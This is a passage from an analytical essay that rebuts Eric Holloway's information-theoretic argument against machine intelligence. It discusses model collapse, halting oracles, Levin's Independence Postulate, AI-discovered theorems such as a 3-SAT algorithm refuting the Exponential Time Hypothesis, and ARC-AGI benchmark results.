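Holloway also pointed to experimental evidence in *Can AI Really Start Doing Evil Stuff All By Itself?* (Mind Matters, 2024), where he cited model collapse as a case of conservation of information. He wrote that an AI trained on its own material "continuously loses information, until it can only generate gibberish".

The effect is real. In the best-known study, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes the important condition, which is that each model trains only on what the previous one generated. According to UCLA's summary of this and similar experiments, the output can become gibberish, or one image repeated over and over, within a few generations.

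A simple calculation shows that most of the loss comes from discarding the earlier data. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 1,000 measurements. It then generates 1,000 artificial heights around its estimate, with the correct spread, and the next model sees only those. Every round adds a new sampling error as large as the first, so after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 101 times the original. If each round instead adds its 1,000 artificial heights to all the earlier data, the new batch makes up half of the data in the first round, a third in the second and so on, so its errors affect the estimate less and less. The expected squared error is then the original multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never reaches 1.65.

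*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same result for AI models, which avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data. Holloway is right that the artificial heights never make the estimate better than the original measurements did. But the inequalities he uses set only an upper limit on information. The slide into gibberish comes from discarding the original data, and a process that keeps that data can stay at the limit indefinitely.

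Checking synthetic data can improve a model as well as prevent decay. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, the unchecked digits had badly degraded, while those that had passed an outside verifier were clear. Their mathematical analysis of a simple statistical model found that a verifier can improve the model at first, but that the model eventually settles at the verifier's knowledge. That fits Holloway's view well if the verifier is a person. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from another mathematical model, in which systems degenerate whenever their outside input shrinks and cannot improve without continuous "external anchoring".

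AlphaZero is a difficult case for this view because it improved by training only on its own games. Its verifier was the rules of chess, which define checkmate regardless of how the position arose. If those rules count as external anchoring, then the anchor can be a few hundred bytes that never change, and a machine can use it to go far beyond what its makers know.

Language models have no such rulebook for most of what they write, and the shortage of good data is a practical problem for them. Aaron Snoswell of the Queensland University of Technology warns that AI-written text is getting harder to filter out of the web. He cites an industry insider's report that companies sometimes discard as much as 90 per cent of the data they collect for training, and he concludes that developers still need human data.

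### AI systems that help to build AI

As of late 2026, AI systems help to build their successors by writing code for their developers, helping to design chips and generating training data. Finzi and colleagues cite several studies in which such synthetic data made models more capable, although a naive reading of the data processing inequality would suggest that it adds nothing.

Holloway's 2023 inequality does not apply to this work, because the system is not closed and new information comes in at every round. Developers decide what to build and which results to keep, code has to run and pass its tests, chips have to work, and new models continue to learn from human writing. Because of these outside inputs, the successes are not evidence that a language model could keep improving with no people, tests or new data. AlphaZero did so in games where the rules could settle every result, but most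 of the work of building a better AI system has no rules that can settle whether a change is an improvement.

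## Why would human minds be exempt?

Levin's law applies to any computation, whether a brain or a machine performs it. If human thought is a computation that also draws on chance, people cannot create information about an independent target either. Their knowledge must then have come from evolution, experience and teaching, and a machine could in principle draw on the same sources. So Holloway's claim that machines can never overtake their makers requires people to have an ability that no computer has, which he suggests is an ability to solve cases of the halting problem.

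### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. For example, a program could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so knowing whether it stops would settle the conjecture. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but waiting can never prove that it runs forever.

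Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If some program H could, we could write a program D that runs H to check whether D itself stops, then loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. H's output for D would be wrong either way. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that always gives the right answer, so by Turing's proof it cannot be a program.

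Jonathan Bartlett, research director of the Blyth Institute, proposed modelling the human mind as such an oracle. In *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (Mind Matters, 2019), he explained the idea in terms of axioms, the starting assumptions from which mathematicians prove theorems. He argued that computers can only derive theorems, while people seem able to come up with new axioms. A computer can recognise programs that halt, but only by traits a person has told it to look for. Bartlett considered whether people have a fixed stock of axioms and will one day use them up, in which case computers might match the human mind. He thought this unlikely, given the history of mathematics.

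The obvious objection is that nobody can say whether a program halts if the answer depends on an unsolved problem. Holloway replied in 2018 that people might be partial halting oracles. A full oracle can solve an infinite set of problems. If one is removed, no computer can solve all the rest, and the same can be true if infinitely many are removed. He imagined an inventor who describes a software product to a computer and has it try every possible program until one fits the description. Many of these programs never halt, so a partial oracle would speed up the search by discarding some of them. Holloway concluded in Mind Matters that such effects could reveal an oracle. But an ordinary program that recognises simple endless loops would also speed up the search.

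### Would an oracle break Levin's law?

Holloway says he has a formal proof, titled "Breaking the Law of Information Non-Growth", that partial halting oracles break the law. He gave the main idea in *Eric Holloway*, the forum thread about his compression experiment. An oracle could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string, which no program can do, and this would make the law easy to violate. He added that a limited oracle could do the same.

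He is right about a full oracle. In *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, another thread on the forum, Swamidass sketched how a machine with one would calculate K(x). It would go through every program in order of length, skip those that the oracle identifies as endless, and run the others. The first to print x is the shortest program for x, and its length is K(x). The law fails, for example, when the target is the list of correct halting answers for all programs of up to 1,000 bits. The list has a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, but a machine with an oracle could print it after receiving only the number 1,000, which takes a dozen or so bits to describe.

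Levin points out, however, that his inequalities still hold if every algorithm has access to the same oracle. When programs can consult the oracle, the list of halting answers takes only a few bits to describe, so printing it adds no information. The machine has an advantage over an ordinary computer because it can look up answers the computer can't access. That fits Holloway's statement in *Intelligence and Halting Oracles* that any function supplying missing information must already contain it. But it also means that people with an oracle would be receiving information, not creating it.

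The claim about partial oracles is false in general. Logicians have constructed sets of numbers that a computer can list, although no computer can always tell whether a given number will ever appear on the list. For some of these sets, access to the set shortens no string's shortest description by more than a fixed number of bits. Whether 7 will ever appear is a halting question, because a program can search the list for 7 and stop if it finds it. A device that answered all such questions about one of these sets would therefore be a partial halting oracle. But it would leave every string's complexity almost unchanged, so by Levin's version of the law for algorithms with an oracle, it could not break the original law by more than a constant. Holloway would have to show that people have a stronger oracle than this.

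In *Programmer* (2024), an excerpt from his chapter in a Discovery Institute book, the programmer Winston Ewert uses the halting problem to argue directly against the Singularity. He claims that an accurate partial halting detector can come only from a more powerful one. If so, people could build only machines weaker than themselves, and no AI system could build one even slightly better than itself. Ewert also infers that the human mind must ultimately come from an intelligence that is not a computation.

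A simple program is a counterexample to his premise. It runs any program it is given for a million steps, reports "halts" if that program stops, and otherwise gives no answer, so it is never wrong. By changing one number, it can produce a detector that waits two million steps and recognises everything the first one did and more. Detectors of endless loops can improve too. Holloway recalls in Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem* (2021) that as a student he thought of checking whether a program's memory ever returned to an earlier state. If it does, a program with no outside input will loop forever, and a detector with more storage can catch longer loops. No series of such upgrades will recognise every endless program, but Ewert gives no independent reason to think that people can either.

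### Do people have an oracle?

Holloway's main evidence that people have an oracle is that programmers write complicated code that reliably halts, although formally proving that even simple programs halt is very hard. But programmers choose what to write, and can build their programs from parts that obviously finish, such as a loop that runs once for each name on a list. The halting problem is hard because it also covers programs that nobody designed to be easy to understand.

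In *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, Swamidass described a program whose halting is hard to predict. It checks whether a very large logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. The program loops forever if the formula is satisfiable and stops if it isn't. A full halting oracle could determine whether the program stops, but no person could do so for a hard enough formula. Swamidass added that software, like people, can judge halting imperfectly.

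Another participant joked that his dog was a partial halting oracle, because it ran less hard after a ball thrown uphill, knowing that the ball would stop. Dogs and computers do qualify if a partial oracle is anything that sometimes answers correctly. If it has to outdo every possible computer, no finite record of correct answers can prove that a person is one, because a program could store the same answers in a table. To rule out such a table, a person would have to give answers containing more information about halting than their brain and experience could have supplied. Programmers' success at writing ordinary code falls far short of that standard.

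Swamidass was wrong, though, to call halting oracles logically impossible. Holloway answered that Turing's proof covers only Turing machines, the idealised computers that Turing defined. He said he would concede that intelligent design was false if anyone proved that Turing machines could carry out every possible process. The user BruceS supported him on the logic, noting that Turing had invented oracles and reasoned about them consistently. Some solutions of Einstein's equations describe spacetimes in which a computer might solve problems that no Turing machine can, although nobody knows whether the real universe has such regions.

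In 2021, Holloway also correctly answered the objection that someone could write a program that does the opposite of whatever he predicts, so he could never be right about it. The same trick would defeat a machine that had an infinite table of the halting answers for all ordinary programs, so failing on that program does not prove that a person lacks access to the table. Holloway reasoned that if people could outdo all algorithms, they would have to be in contact with "an infinite, non-physical realm". That conclusion depends on showing that people can outdo all algorithms, which he has not done. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, points out that no argument that thought is uncomputable has won general acceptance, unlike Turing's proof about halting.

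Holloway makes another argument, which does not involve halting, in Mind Matters' *Could Our Minds Be Bigger Than Even a Multiverse?* He reasons that human writing shares a great deal of information with the writer's mind. Producing N bits of such information by chance would take about 2ᴺ attempts, more than the universe has room for even at N = 1,000. This rules out pure chance. But a photograph can share millions of bits with the scene in front of the camera, and the camera needs only one attempt because light carries the information in. Holloway replies to this kind of point that any process favouring the right outcome would need even more information to begin with. But a writer has an obvious source of information in a lifetime of seeing, hearing and reading.

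### Levin's own view

Levin wrote *Forbidden Information* partly in answer to a hope of the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel had proved that no program can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every statement of arithmetic. But he thought people might still answer every clear yes-or-no question in mathematics, because new axioms keep becoming evident to them in a way a machine cannot imitate. Bartlett holds a similar view of the mind.

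Levin proved that any method of settling all the relevant statements of n bits would provide nearly n bits of information about one particular mathematical sequence, more than computation and chance can be expected to supply. To extend this limit to people, he needs an assumption about the physical world, which he calls the Independence Postulate. Suppose that an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and that k bits of directions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Then

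I(X : Y) < k + n + c,

where c is a small constant. X and Y can each be enormously complex, but they cannot have much more in common than their short descriptions allow. If Y is the sequence of all mathematical publications, for example, it has little information about the sequence of all true statements of arithmetic. The postulate applies however the mathematicians chose their axioms.

Levin does not claim to have proved his postulate. He argues that scientists seem able to explain complicated processes in terms of simpler ones, using deterministic and random models, and that neither kind of model can increase information about a target. A process that produced unlimited information about a target would have to contain an elementary part that nobody could explain further. Levin grants that such sources "cannot be ruled out". He compares his postulate to the principle that nobody can generate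 power from uniform heat, which also has strong support but no proof.

Holloway therefore rejects Levin's postulate, not his theorem, when he proposes that the mind is such a source. To support this proposal, he needs evidence from what people can do.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics looks like a promising place to find that evidence, because mathematicians seem to produce truths that nobody had before. But a computer can check whether a text is a valid proof from a given set of axioms. It can therefore go through all possible texts in order of length until it reaches a proof of a given statement. The search program is short and works for every provable statement, so for the first proof it finds,

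K(proof) ≤ K(statement) + O(1).

A theorem that takes one line to state may need a 300-page proof, but that proof's complexity is hardly greater than the theorem's. A mathematician's own version may be more complex because of its wording and choice of route, but coin flips could supply that kind of complexity too. As with perfect chess, the search would usually take impossibly long, so finding a proof can be a great achievement, but it does not create information in Levin's sense.

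New axioms could in principle add information about mathematical truth. But the standard axioms of set theory fit on a page and support almost all of modern mathematics. Levin's postulate allows people to have that much information without an oracle.

Holloway took a different view of mathematical discovery in Mind Matters' *Will Artificial Intelligence Revolutionize Math?* (2024). He was responding to the mathematician Thomas Fink, who had suggested that AI could test conjectures quickly by looking for counterexamples. Holloway argued that a good theorem requires novelty, which no machine can create, and that a search for a counterexample might go on forever if none exists. He also took NP-completeness, a property of many hard search problems, to mean that a slight increase in a problem's difficulty makes it exponentially harder. He concluded that the job of discovering novel theorems "is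 safe forever more". The website's author page, *Eric Holloway*, has the milder "quite safe at present".

AI systems have since made discoveries of both kinds. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* describes how one found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. The system seems to have combined learned intuition with a large computer search. Holloway was right that a search may never end, but this limits human searches too.

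The most striking case his argument has to account for is a theorem about NP-completeness. 3-SAT is an NP-complete version of the problem in Swamidass's example, in which each clause of the formula has at most three variables. Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, using 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has been formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

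An AI system had thus discovered a novel theorem that refuted a precise form of the exponential growth Holloway had relied on. The result may have no practical use. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis at about the same time, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Large problems therefore remain as hard in practice as Holloway thought, but his prediction was about discovering theorems.

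Holloway could reply that Claude learned from human mathematicians and merely recombined their work. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* gives this some support, since it classes the AI advances other than counterexamples as new applications of known techniques. But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors. The computer scientist Donald Knuth spent several weeks on a problem that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved, and he called the solution an advance in "creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026).

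Holloway faces a dilemma. If a new theorem counts as new information, machines that have proved new theorems have created information. If it doesn't, because the axioms and the statement already determined the proof, human theorems are not evidence that people create information either.

### Choosing the questions

One possible answer is that people add information by choosing what to prove. The mathematician Venkatesh quotes an earlier author, Huntington, who observed that postulates may determine the answer to a question but never require anyone to ask it. Huntington attributed the question to "human volition". Emily Riehl, also a mathematician, said in Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that deciding which theorems are interesting matters as much as proving them, and that she had not seen AI systems make such decisions.

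The bound on K(proof) makes this reply stronger than it may seem. If a proof is hardly more complex than its statement, then whoever chooses the statement supplies nearly all the information. But the amount is small, and a program can generate statements at random without knowing any mathematics. The difficult part is choosing one that mathematicians will care about. Their books and papers contain information about their interests, so a machine that learned to choose well would not have to create that information. Riehl's observation was about what AI systems had done so far, and no theorem of Levin's implies it will remain true.

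People can also contribute very little to the question. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about that function. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The conjecture came from human mathematics, but Claude made the mathematical choices that led to the new bound.

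### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Holloway proposed a more direct comparison in Mind Matters' *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?* (2024). He wanted something like the experiments on Bell's inequality, which showed that entangled particles do things that a whole class of physical theories forbids. If people could pass even one known limit on algorithms, he reasoned, human-like AI would be impossible. His candidate for such a test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People solved about 85 per cent of the puzzles, and the best program solved 30 per cent.

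Holloway argued that a solver has to derive a new principle, so "we can model the puzzle solver as a halting oracle". He concluded that human success strongly suggests the mind is not an algorithm. This doesn't follow, because each puzzle has a finite answer that some program can print, and solving it doesn't require knowing whether an arbitrary program halts. The gap in scores showed only that people were better than the programs of 2024. Holloway acknowledged that it remained to be seen how well the results would hold up.

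They have not held up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the set Holloway discussed. The winning score was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system worked offline, so it could not have consulted a person or a larger model over the internet.

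ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the solver into interactive environments without stating any rules or goal. Scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a different setup, called a provider adapter, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Faisal reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with an adapter.

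If consistently solving such puzzles indicated a halting oracle, these programs would be halting oracles, but Turing proved that no program can be one. The scores do not prove that the human mind is an algorithm, or that the programs think as people do. Chollet, quoted by Willison, said that passing the first ARC-AGI test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but reveals little about how close a system is to human intelligence.
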